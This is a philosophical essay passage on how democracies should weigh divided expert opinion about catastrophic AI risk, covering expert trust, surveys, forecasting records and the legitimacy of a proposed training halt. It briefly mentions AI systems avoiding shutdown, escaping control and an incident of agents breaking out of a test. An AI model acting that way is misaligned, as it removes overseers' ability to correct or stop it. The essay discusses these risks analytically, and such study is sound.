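Anderson (2011) is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust on many scientific questions, and that democracies can therefore rely on science without losing their legitimacy. Citizens need to assess three things about each expert, then find out whether the trustworthy ones agree.

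One way to assess people's expertise is to rank them by their training and standing in the field. Laypeople rank lowest, followed by people with a general science degree, scientists from other fields, and scientists with a relevant skill, such as statistics. Above them are people with a doctorate in the field, then those who publish regularly in it, those whose findings others build on, and the field's leaders. Anderson thinks the weight of someone's testimony should rise steeply near the top of the ranking.

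Honesty is in doubt if a person has a conflict of interest, has faked data, cherry-picks statistics or keeps misrepresenting opponents. The remaining check is whether the person responds to evidence and criticism. Scientists fail it if they refuse without good reason to share data, avoid peer review, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In Anderson's example, a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to whales, and the critic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic hasn't answered.

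To find out whether experts agree, citizens can look at reviews of the published research, surveys of specialists and reports by leading scientific bodies. Anderson tested this on climate change, using only a simple web search. She found a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gave a probability of at least 90% that human activity had caused most of the warming. She also found a survey of research papers, of which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

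The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent for AI to the IPCC's reports, and it describes experts as divided on the question of human extinction. Anderson advises laypeople in this position to suspend judgement until the experts converge. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but the committee has to vote even while the experts disagree.

### Experts in what?

Anderson's ladder assumes that people know which field a question belongs to. Getting this wrong can exclude people who know something essential. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after radioactive fallout from Chernobyl reached their pastures. Government scientists thought the problem was about isotopes, soil and vegetation, so they saw no reason to consult the farmers. If they had treated it as a problem of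 keeping sheep on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been experts too.

The question of AI catastrophe has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It involves engineering questions, such as whether a system can copy itself, and political ones, such as whether governments would respond to early warnings. No academic field covers all of them, and at least four groups can claim to know part of the answer.

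Machine-learning researchers understand how developers build AI systems, and the most eminent are at the top of Anderson's ladder in their own field. But on catastrophic risk, many may rank closer to the statistician who helps out in another discipline.

Safety researchers study the danger directly, so their expertise is more relevant, but their judgments are less independent, since many of those in the 2023 collaboration probably moved in the same circles. People may also go into safety research because they are already worried, in which case their concern is partly a cause of their expertise rather than a result of it.

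Professional forecasters are hard to rank as experts. Most of them would be near the bottom of Anderson's ladder because they have no training in AI, but near the top by Goldman's preferred test because they have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters, so a committee that used the ladder would lean towards 20%, and one that relied on general track records would lean towards 0.12%.

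Company staff see new systems before anyone else, but they have a conflict of interest, which can bias them toward either dismissing or exaggerating danger. A company that dismisses a danger protects its sales, while one that warns of danger may attract investors by making its product sound powerful, or may want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Staff also fail one of Anderson's tests of responsibility if their employer keeps data from outsiders without good reason. The committee should probably give most weight to staff who report something specific that outsiders can check and that their employer would have preferred to keep quiet.

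### Does knowing more about safety make experts more worried?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey by Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge. He wanted to know whether AI experts who doubt the danger have come across the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 personal contacts, and safety researchers from his fellowship programme.

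This survey defined "expert" broadly. Either a year of professional experience in machine learning or graduate coursework was enough to qualify. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. That 9% amounts to only about eight people, so their average answers could easily have been different.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of safety research. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems that become more capable than people, 58% had at most heard of the term.

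Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

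That is possible, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers may also have contributed to the correlation, because they knew the terms best and were much less likely than the others to call the risks overstated.

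Field also ran a small experiment that bears on his explanation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. Reading for under five minutes is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, if sceptics had simply never heard the arguments, one might have expected the warnings to make more difference.

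He found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. These beliefs correlated with policy preferences. Respondents who thought nobody should ever build AI that surpasses the best human scientists strongly disagreed that it could always be turned off, while those who wanted it soon tended to agree. The survey can't show whether people's beliefs about control determine the policy they want, or whether they believe whatever suits that policy.

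A committee could easily read too much agreement into the results. Field reports that 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. They may think the risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it, but the committee still can't infer from these answers how likely they think a catastrophe is.

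### What a good forecasting record shows

Superforecasters have a weaker record on AI than on geopolitics. According to Todd's comparison, they were among those who most underestimated recent progress, although researchers have also had to move their forecasts earlier. So the group with the best general record seems to have done worse on AI than the specialists.

This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters on AI, but it is less informative about catastrophe. Most of the forecasts we can already check are about capability, which is only one of the things a loss of control would require. In 2023, both camps already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. Faster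 progress would also leave less time to prepare, so the true effect should be larger, but it would have to be enormous to bring the estimate near 20%.

Waiting also won't reveal which camp is right about the catastrophe itself. If we assume for simplicity that each camp spreads its estimate evenly over the years to 2100, then after ten years without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought both camps equally likely to be right should favour the sceptics by odds of only about 1.03 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence will be strong but too late to use. Goldman's astronomer, by contrast, can build up a track record because eclipses happen repeatedly and observers survive to check the predictions.

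Short-term accuracy provides some indirect evidence, because people use the same habits of thought on different questions. If the sceptics underestimated progress in AI because they assumed that the world changes slowly, they have some reason to trust that assumption less when they estimate danger. Likewise, if the concerned group's long theoretical arguments led to correct predictions, that would count in favour of using such arguments. But an argument that correctly predicts how fast AI will improve may still be wrong about what AI will do.

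Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are open to much the same biases. That seems too sweeping for fields where experts get rapid feedback, such as weather forecasting, but it is more worrying for catastrophic AI risk, where nobody has ever had feedback.

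### How much agreement should it take?

If the committee can't choose between the experts, it may have to ask how much they need to agree before their advice settles anything. Collins and Evans describe the underlying dilemma in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*: referring technical decisions to the widest democratic process risks paralysis, but leaving them to the best experts invites popular opposition.

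Their later work with Weinel separates two aspects of a decision, which they call "phases" although both may be present at the same time. In the technical phase, people try to establish what the world is like. Only those with relevant expertise or experience are entitled to take part, and they can't delegate to someone who lacks it. The political phase is about preferences and priorities, and everyone with a stake in the outcome may take part, either directly or through a representative.

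Collins and colleagues hold that the political phase always takes priority in a democracy. In their view, politicians may reject expert advice, however strongly the experts agree, but they must not misrepresent how strong that agreement is. Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010), in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, add that a society should answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicise the answers as widely as possible, before it makes the decision, which is always political.

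One of their examples applies closely to AI. Physicists have rejected a claim that strong bursts of gravitational waves reach the earth. Suppose somebody suggests that such waves, combined with the effects of living near power lines, might cause cancer. This wouldn't make the waves any more likely to exist, so physicists should still reject the claim. But politicians might reasonably take an unlikely danger more seriously because so much would be at stake. A legislature could likewise accept the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and still vote for a halt, or vote against one despite a warning of 20%, but it couldn't honestly tell the public that the experts agree.

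The table compares this view with Anderson's and with Peter's rule, from the previous section, that citizens decide when nobody meets her three conditions for expert authority. The last column shows how each view applies to the halt proposal.

| | When experts no longer settle the matter | Who takes over | The halt proposal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | When trustworthy experts from varied backgrounds have not reached a consensus | Nobody takes over the scientific question, and laypeople suspend judgement on it | The committee has no agreed estimate of the risk to adopt |
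| Collins and colleagues | They never settle the policy, only the technical questions within it | Citizens and politicians, who decide the policy from the start | The committee may vote either way, but must admit that the experts are divided |
| Peter | When nobody meets her conditions of evidence, identification and competence | Citizens, through a legitimate procedure | Citizens decide on the halt as a whole, and specialists may keep authority over parts of it |

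All three views currently leave the halt to a political decision, but they would have different implications if the experts converged. Suppose that by 2030 nearly every serious expert put the risk at 20%. Anderson would advise citizens to believe that estimate, even if a handful of scientists dissented. If those experts also met Peter's conditions on what to do, the legislature would have to follow them. Collins and colleagues would still let the legislature refuse, as long as it admitted what advice it was rejecting.

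That last position could allow a legislature to ignore a unanimous warning, which is hard to accept if the warning is about mass death. But it has the practical advantage of needing no threshold for agreement, because Collins and colleagues would have the strength of a consensus reported to the people deciding, without transferring power from one group to another. Anderson and Peter both need a threshold, and neither gives a number.

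Collins and colleagues doubt that politicians or the public can reliably measure that strength, and cite the false alarm over the MMR vaccine. They don't fully trust the experts to do it either, because of the case of the sheep farmers. They propose a mixed group of specialists in the field and social scientists who understand how expertise works, and call it "the Owls" after a bird that can look in opposite directions. For the halt proposal, such a group could report which disputes are real, which kinds of expert are on each side, and whether those experts reached their views independently.

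### Dissent for hire

People who dislike an expert consensus can try to make the experts appear divided. Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who describes campaigners producing supposed experts with no credible scientific record, picking out the few papers that challenge the dominant view, and demanding a standard of proof that no research could meet. Caudill also describes a plan in the first Trump administration for an internal group to refute the consensus on climate change. Fifteen senators objected that a sceptic with fossil-fuel funding would be conducting an "adversarial peer review".

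Anderson's checks work fairly well against crude versions of this. A spokesman with no research record ranks low on the ladder, and one who never answers criticism fails the test of responsiveness. A capable scientist who sincerely doubts the danger, and whom a company has chosen to fund for that reason, is much harder to detect. Everything this scientist says may be true, and the company has influenced the debate only by helping one side reach more people. The committee can ask every witness to name their funders, and it can ask whether their objections would carry any weight without that money.

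The main disagreement about AI risk doesn't look manufactured. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration understood the arguments they rejected. The funder's staff had recommended some of the concerned participants, so any pressure from the funder was more likely to favour concern. Disputes over particular test results are easier to manufacture, since a developer can hire someone to criticise one evaluation without defending a whole view of the future.

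Who gains from manufactured dissent depends on the burden of proof. If a government may restrict AI only when experts agree that it is dangerous, developers gain from prolonging the dispute. The halt proposal reverses that burden by stopping training until the developer has shown that a system is safe. An opponent of AI could then prevent training by manufacturing doubts about every safety test, and developers would have a motive to manufacture agreement. The committee should therefore expect attempts to distort the evidence whichever rule it chooses, and apply the same checks to alarming and reassuring witnesses.

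### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Consensus among experts can be weaker evidence than it seems. Few experts copy a colleague completely, but people in one field often learn from the same few teachers, and a novice can't easily tell how much of their agreement comes from that shared training.

Shared interests have a similar effect. Goldman suggests that researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders when their funding depends on it. Each side in the AI debate can accuse the other of this. Safety researchers would find it harder to raise money if everyone concluded that AI was harmless, and many machine-learning researchers' careers depend on continued development. The accusation fits both sides equally well, so it doesn't help the committee choose between them, but it is a reason to be cautious about agreement within either group.

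Agreement between the two camps is better evidence than a much larger number of signatures from one of them. Anderson thinks a consensus is robust when it unites people who differ in their fields, methods and sources of evidence, because they can catch each other's biases. In 2023 the two camps read the evidence very differently but still agreed that tests of dangerous abilities were worth taking seriously.

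### Could NeurIPS build a consensus?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that the conference try to create agreement instead of waiting for it. He points out that many organisations produce evidence about AI and that the *International AI Safety Report* brings it together, but he could find no established way for scientists to work out what they jointly believe. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and he thinks the conference's size and reputation would make it credible to both researchers and policymakers. When he wrote, the United Nations had not yet formed its scientific panel on AI, and he considered the panel's function unclear.

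Bommasani's model is the IPCC. Its authors come from a broad pool of nominees and reach conclusions by discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may describe rival interpretations. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. For NeurIPS, he suggests starting with trials that need few resources, such as a standing working group, a special category of papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

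He chooses narrow topics, such as which tests of AI systems are valid enough for regulators to use, and whether the amount of computing used in training is a good way to decide which systems a law should cover. Some researchers defend that measure, some reject it as a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with a more direct measure of the danger. The halt proposal needs answers to both questions because it depends on a capability level and on evidence of safety. NeurIPS would be a reasonable place to look for those answers, since its members design and run tests of AI systems.

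Field recruited mostly from NeurIPS authors, and more than half of his respondents had at most heard of two central ideas in safety research. A majority view among them would be informative about how AI systems work, but it would be a weaker basis for settling the overall risk, because that also depends on whether a system would escape control and how governments would react. The working group would need safety researchers, forecasters and social scientists with equal standing.

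Another problem, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that AI companies provide much of the conference's funding, attendance and leadership. He thinks NeurIPS can handle this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to a colleague. If a large share of the members would lose money under a strict rule, there may be too few members without a conflict to answer the question. Publishing the answers of industry and independent researchers separately would at least show whether the two groups' answers differ.

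Bommasani also reports the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can exclude or play down extreme possibilities, because scientists find it easier to agree on expected outcomes, for which they have numbers. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A joint statement from them might therefore leave out catastrophe altogether, and a legislator could easily take the omission to mean that the risk is low.

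His reply to people who think AI researchers are too divided for this is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. But they had decades, and the committee needs to vote long before NeurIPS could match the IPCC's six reports in 37 years. The surveys might be useful sooner. If NeurIPS asked the same researchers for their estimates before and after a serious debate, it could begin to show whether the wide spread of opinion in the large surveys persists after discussion, which nobody has tested on that scale. A single conference session would be too short, but the working group could continue the debate throughout the year and publish the range of estimates alongside any agreed statement.

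## Can any procedure be legitimate when the facts are disputed?

A scientific consensus would come too late for the committee's vote, so the losing side will still believe the winners have the facts wrong. Suppose the committee rejects the halt proposal and Ines thinks this may lead to disaster. If the decision is legitimate, she has a reason to respect it anyway. Kappel finds that every familiar account of what could make such a decision legitimate fails in some realistic cases.

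### Five requirements

Kappel starts from what legitimacy is for. In the liberal tradition he follows, people who can't agree on the best policy can still accept a common one, as long as they agree that it is legitimate. He thinks legitimacy can play this role only if it meets five requirements:

- Distinctness: being legitimate is different from being right or just, so a person can think a policy mistaken and still accept its legitimacy.
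- Determinateness: if people frame the decision properly and the political system works properly, at least one option is legitimate.
- Accessibility: under the same conditions, people can find out which options are legitimate and agree that they are.
- Non-arbitrariness: if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the procedure, then some of what makes a decision legitimate also tends to make it correct, or is evidence that it is correct.
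- Reason-giving: people have a moral reason to comply with a legitimate decision, though other reasons may outweigh it, and reasonable people who believe it legitimate have some motivation to comply.

The non-arbitrariness requirement comes from Estlund's work. If a legislature were no more likely than a coin toss to find the right policy, Ines could fairly ask why she should obey it. Kappel adds that being slightly more reliable than a coin toss is not enough if a much more reliable procedure is available.

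It is hard for a procedure to be both accessible and non-arbitrary. Anything that reliably points to the correct policy has to be connected to the disputed fact, so the two sides will probably disagree about it too. They can easily agree on who won a vote, but the result may have little to do with which policy is correct.

### Eight candidates

Kappel applies the requirements to the Affirmers and Deniers, who disagree only about P. For the halt proposal, P is the claim that a system above the capability level would escape control. The table lists candidates for the "legitimizer", Kappel's term for whatever makes a policy legitimate.

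| Candidate | The legitimate policy is the one that... | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | both groups would rank highest if they believed the truth about P | Distinctness and accessibility |
| Full rationality | both would rank highest if their beliefs about P were fully rational | Accessibility if the evidence permits only one rational belief, determinateness if it permits several |
| Reasonability | both would rank highest if their beliefs about P were reasonable | Determinateness, or accessibility if the standard is strict |
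| Convergence | comes highest among the options on which their actual rankings overlap | Determinateness |
| Common ground | both would rank highest using only the reasonable beliefs they share | Non-arbitrariness, and probably reason-giving |
| Majority voting | both would rank highest if they accepted the majority's view of P | Non-arbitrariness in many cases, and accessibility |
| Delegation to experts | both would rank highest if they accepted the experts' view of P | Accessibility, unless both groups recognise the same experts |
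| Delegation to policy makers | elected politicians adopt, on whatever view of P they see fit | Non-arbitrariness |

If a policy were legitimate only when the beliefs behind it were true, Ines and Omar would disagree about the legitimacy of the halt for the same reason that they disagree about P. Neither could call a policy legitimate but mistaken. If the beliefs had only to be fully rational, a policy could be both, because a rational belief can be false. But if the evidence permits only one rational belief, each of them will claim to hold it, and if it permits several, the standard doesn't single out one policy.

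The two sides could more easily agree that both are reasonable, in Kappel's undemanding sense that each has made a sincere and careful effort. Two reasonable beliefs can still support different policies. A stricter standard might exclude one of the beliefs, but whoever held that belief would deny failing it.

Kappel illustrates convergence with a summer holiday. He ranks Denmark first, Italy second and Poland third, and his wife ranks them in the reverse order, so they settle on Italy, the second choice of both. Convergence gives no answer when there are only two options and the groups rank them in opposite orders. The committee could add compulsory testing without a halt as a third option, but whoever drafted the list could then determine the result.

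To find common ground, the groups set aside every factual belief they don't share. Since they have the same values, they will then agree on a policy, but it will ignore the fact that matters most. Kappel points out that a climate policy chosen without any view on whether people are warming the planet could be catastrophic. Someone who believes that people are warming the planet would have little reason to comply with it.

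Kappel grants that it would be absurd to decide by vote what the facts are. The vote would only choose which view of P the government acts on. Majorities are a good guide to the truth only under certain conditions, including that voters are on average more likely than not to be right. Each side has a theory of why the other side's voters are misled, so the losers will usually think the majority was not competent on this question.

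Delegation to experts has a similar weakness. Kappel argues that the groups can rationally disagree about P only if they also disagree about who the experts on P are. Delegation works when both sides recognise the same experts. The two camps on AI could therefore delegate tests of dangerous abilities to an organisation such as METR, but no one has the same standing with both camps on P as a whole.

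Delegation to policy makers is close to what many democracies do. Politicians act on whatever view of the facts convinces them and appoint the experts they like, and voters can remove them. But politicians may choose a view of P for reasons unrelated to its truth. Kappel thinks delegation makes most sense if we give up the idea that the right policy depends on P and count any outcome of a fair process as correct. That is very hard to accept for AI. If a system would escape control, a fair decision to allow the system would not make it safe, and would be a mistake by the groups' shared values.

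### Can procedures be rescued?

The simplest solution Kappel considers is to say that legitimacy matters only in disputes about values. He rejects this because liberals such as Rawls explain the need for legitimacy partly by how hard it is to know the right answers in morality and religion, and factual questions can be just as hard.

Dropping one of the requirements is no easier. The non-arbitrariness requirement causes much of the trouble, but without it Kappel sees little reason to care whether a policy is legitimate. It would not apply if there were no correct policy, but by his definition of correctness, that would mean there was no truth about P.

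The view Kappel calls disjunctivism is more promising. It doesn't require a single legitimizer to work in every case, as long as at least one works in each. The committee could leave the design of safety tests to an organisation both sides trust and put other questions to a vote. But Kappel warns that two legitimizers may apply to the same case and favour different policies, and that in the deepest disputes none may apply. The dispute over whether to impose the halt at all looks like one of these.

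A government could also use whichever legitimizer comes closest to meeting the requirements, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each one. A legislature's decision is easy for everyone to identify, while a panel of specialists might be more likely to get P right. Kappel doesn't say how much accuracy a society should give up for agreement, and Ines and Omar may disagree about that too.

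Kappel's last suggestion is to treat legitimacy as one good among others. If it were a minimum condition, a government with no legitimate option should adopt no policy, which Kappel calls absurd. Under his suggestion, that government would choose on other grounds, such as expected utility, rights or fairness. Expected utility won't help the committee much, because calculating it requires the probability Ines and Omar disagree about.

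Rawls holds that legitimacy belongs mainly to a constitution and only indirectly to the laws passed under it. Kappel answers that this only raises the question of which institutions should handle disputed facts, and that the main options are the same as before. But Rawls's view seems stronger than Kappel allows. Omar can think the majority is wrong about P and still believe that the legislature does better than chance over the many questions it decides, and losing one vote doesn't require him to change that belief. However, no legislature has a record on AI catastrophe, so the legislature's general record gives him limited reassurance about this decision.

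The appeal to institutions and the search for the least imperfect option together support a modest kind of legitimacy. An elected legislature can ask the losing side to comply because that side had an equal say in electing it and can campaign to reverse the decision, and because there is no other procedure that both sides accept as clearly more reliable. This gives Ines a reason to obey a decision she thinks is wrong, though it doesn't show that the decision is probably right.

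### Science that nobody disputes

Rawls also proposed a limit on the facts that people may use to justify laws. Public justification is the requirement that coercive rules be supported by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept. Rawls, quoted in Reid (2024), *Does public justification face an ‘expert problem’?*, says these reasons may draw on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". Kappel regards this as a version of common ground.

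The effect of the rule depends on who has to find the science uncontroversial. If the public does, the Americans who see no solid evidence of climate change could keep climate science out of the debate. In a later paper that Reid discusses, Kappel proposes a narrower test, under which a factual claim belongs in public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Climate science passes that test, but neither P nor its denial does. Ines therefore couldn't use the danger to justify a halt, and Omar couldn't use the absence of danger to oppose one.

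Some policies might satisfy this restriction. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI, a research organisation concerned about extinction, proposes an "off switch", meaning the capacity to monitor and evaluate frontier AI development and enforce restrictions on it if necessary. MIRI argues that countries could build this without agreeing that a halt is needed. It seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wanted to, and the same capacity would also reduce risks such as terrorism.

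The off switch is probably easier to justify to Omar than the halt, but it would cost money and give governments new powers over developers, and a person who thinks the danger is imaginary may object to both. Someone would also have to decide when to use it. MIRI suggests that a disaster that governments recognised as a warning could produce broad agreement on a short pause. Until that happened, Ines and Omar would disagree about using the switch much as they now disagree about the halt.

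### Justifying facts as well as values

Liberals developed public justification mainly for conflicts over religion and morality, and some see no need to extend it to facts. The philosopher Harry Brighouse argued that people's moral beliefs are part of their identity in a way their empirical beliefs are not. Others think factual disputes are easier to settle because people can consult a doctor or an engineer, while nobody has comparable authority on ethics.

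But justifying a coercive rule usually requires both a value and a factual claim. For centuries the Catholic Church defended its right to rule much of Europe by citing a decree attributed to the Roman emperor Constantine. The argument relied on the value that people ought to respect ancient decrees and on the factual claim that Constantine had issued this one. Scholars eventually showed that the decree was a forgery, and the argument failed although nobody had refuted the value. If a government owes citizens a justification for the values behind a law, it is hard to see why it would not also owe them one for the factual claims.

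Factual beliefs can also be part of a person's identity. In the United States, opinions about climate change have become a sign of political allegiance, and someone who changes their mind may lose standing among their friends. People who trust the wrong authorities may be as sincere and careful as those who trust the right ones. This suggests that officials should offer them reasons instead of dismissing them as unreasonable, though it doesn't entitle them to a law that fits their beliefs.

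The case for a duty to justify facts is especially strong for AI, because the main argument for exempting them depends on experts having settled the facts, and here they haven't. An official can't truthfully tell Omar that experts have established the danger, or tell Ines that they have ruled it out.

### Facts that only experts can check

Even if governments have this duty, it is unclear how they could fulfil it when most people can't check the facts. Reid borrows an example of a state that defends a law by saying computer models show the law will improve environmental health. Most citizens could repeat this claim but couldn't explain or test the models.

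If a law were legitimate only when everyone could assess its factual basis, many ordinary laws would be illegitimate. Very few people, for instance, understand the mathematical modelling behind US health insurance regulation. But if expert approval is enough, a person may count as unreasonable for rejecting a claim they never had a realistic chance of understanding. Reid also thinks it unfair to expect everyone to leave the social circles that shaped whom they trust, since this takes time and they may lose friendships or a place in a community.

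A theory of public justification could avoid these problems if it specified when citizens should defer to experts and when they may refuse. Reid thinks existing theories don't do this, and that in cases like the COVID-19 pandemic they tend either to require fairly uncritical deference or to permit almost any factual claim. Anderson's checks on experts are easier to apply to climate change, where there is a stable consensus, than to a new disease like COVID-19, on which experts disagreed and the evidence kept changing.

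Reid suggests that in such conditions science helps mainly by ruling claims out. It could rule out President Trump's suggestion that sunlight inside the body might treat COVID-19, while leaving a wide range of views about how well social distancing worked. Likewise, after the Hugging Face incident, nobody can reasonably base a policy on the claim that AI agents cannot break out of a test, but estimates of the risk as far apart as 0.12% and 20% remain possible.

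One response is that a government may impose very few laws, because it can justify so few to everyone. Reid rejects this for the pandemic, because it would have prevented any effective action and risked severe harm. His objection is convincing there because nearly everyone who studied the virus agreed that it was dangerous. It is harder to use against an AI sceptic, who denies that government inaction would risk severe harm.

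### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about restrictions on AI development. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction.

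They describe three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic:

- Induction uses the frequency of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution say little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.
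- Deduction uses a reliable model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur, because impacts follow physical laws. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
- Subjective judgement doesn't require the forecaster to show any method, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

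They cite the spread in the 2022 tournament as evidence that the subjective estimates are unreliable. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters' estimates ran from almost zero to 1%.

A good track record might make up for the lack of a method, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never announces anything below a floor, ε, of 1%. The second exaggerates every rarer event. The number of forecasts needed to be 95% sure that the first will get the better score is roughly:

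1/ε⁴ = 100 million, using the logarithmic score

1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion, using the Brier score

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events with a true chance below 1%. So exaggeration is easier to detect than the essay suggests. But 1,000 questions about rare events is still a lot, and someone who forecasts ordinary rare events well may not forecast human extinction well.

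Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that forecasters may also underestimate the danger, but do not pursue this because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend them.

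This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would have to explain to the companies and users who lost out why a speculative danger justified their loss. Their principle applies only to policies that restrict freedom, whereas Rawls's rule would keep controversial science out of the case for any policy on such matters, including a permissive one.

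They still favour government policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

### What they have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor kept the principle in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that explains which policies they have in mind. They expect experts to remain divided because their worldviews differ, and they don't think governments can just compromise between those views. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Making AI widely available would spread power, but it might release a dangerous system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, an essay that predicts very rapid progress.

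Instead, they want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. These include funding research on AI risks, requiring developers to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They also recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, although they admit this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation doesn't seem to meet their own standard, though they add that governments should be ready to change course.

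In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay among the foundations of their approach, along with the newer *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry but expected AI's effects to take decades.

Narayanan allows for one important exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk he gave that July, he says his approach holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, he wrote that a fully automated version of this process could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He thought it was arguably a better target for regulation than systems above a computing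 threshold, which the Sanders and Casar bill targets.

A limit on such automation would still restrict developers because of a danger that some experts dispute. Narayanan could say that human oversight is worth having even if the danger is small, so the limit would be easier to justify to a sceptic than a general halt. But a company that expected large benefits from automating its research could reasonably disagree, and he would then need a reason to override its objection.

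### Is permitting development neutral?

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, developers may carry on if the committee can't justify P to the sceptics. Ines could reply that letting them carry on also relies on a disputed factual view, that the danger is small enough to accept. Nobody has justified that view to her, and if it is wrong, she may die as a result.

Many people who fear the risk see the present course as the dangerous choice. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spoke of a "really scary status quo" in Axios' *First look* (2026), a report on an essay that argues for slower development. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asks how many more experts must warn of "the catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress regulates the industry. A liberal government owes these people a justification, as it does other citizens, even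 though their fear doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

In a comment on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander argued that if the risk estimates are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably make the risk worse. He didn't think this justified restrictions, though. He accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

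The best defence of the asymmetry is that a halt uses force against developers and permission uses none. Kappel doubts that governments often have a choice between using force and not using it. Looser rules on genetically modified crops, for example, would still be coercive. Similarly, a state that permits AI training also protects it, by force if necessary, from people who think it could kill them. If an engineer cut the power to a data centre to prevent a disaster, the police would arrest her.

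Kappel adds that even a policy that coerces nobody would need to be justified in light of what people know about its possible consequences. Suppose some scientists think a factory is poisoning a river and others think its waste is harmless. If the government lets the factory continue, the families downstream bear the risk, and they can reasonably ask why. If the government closes the factory and the waste was harmless, the owner has lost a business for nothing. Either choice may wrong somebody, and who it wrongs depends on the disputed fact.

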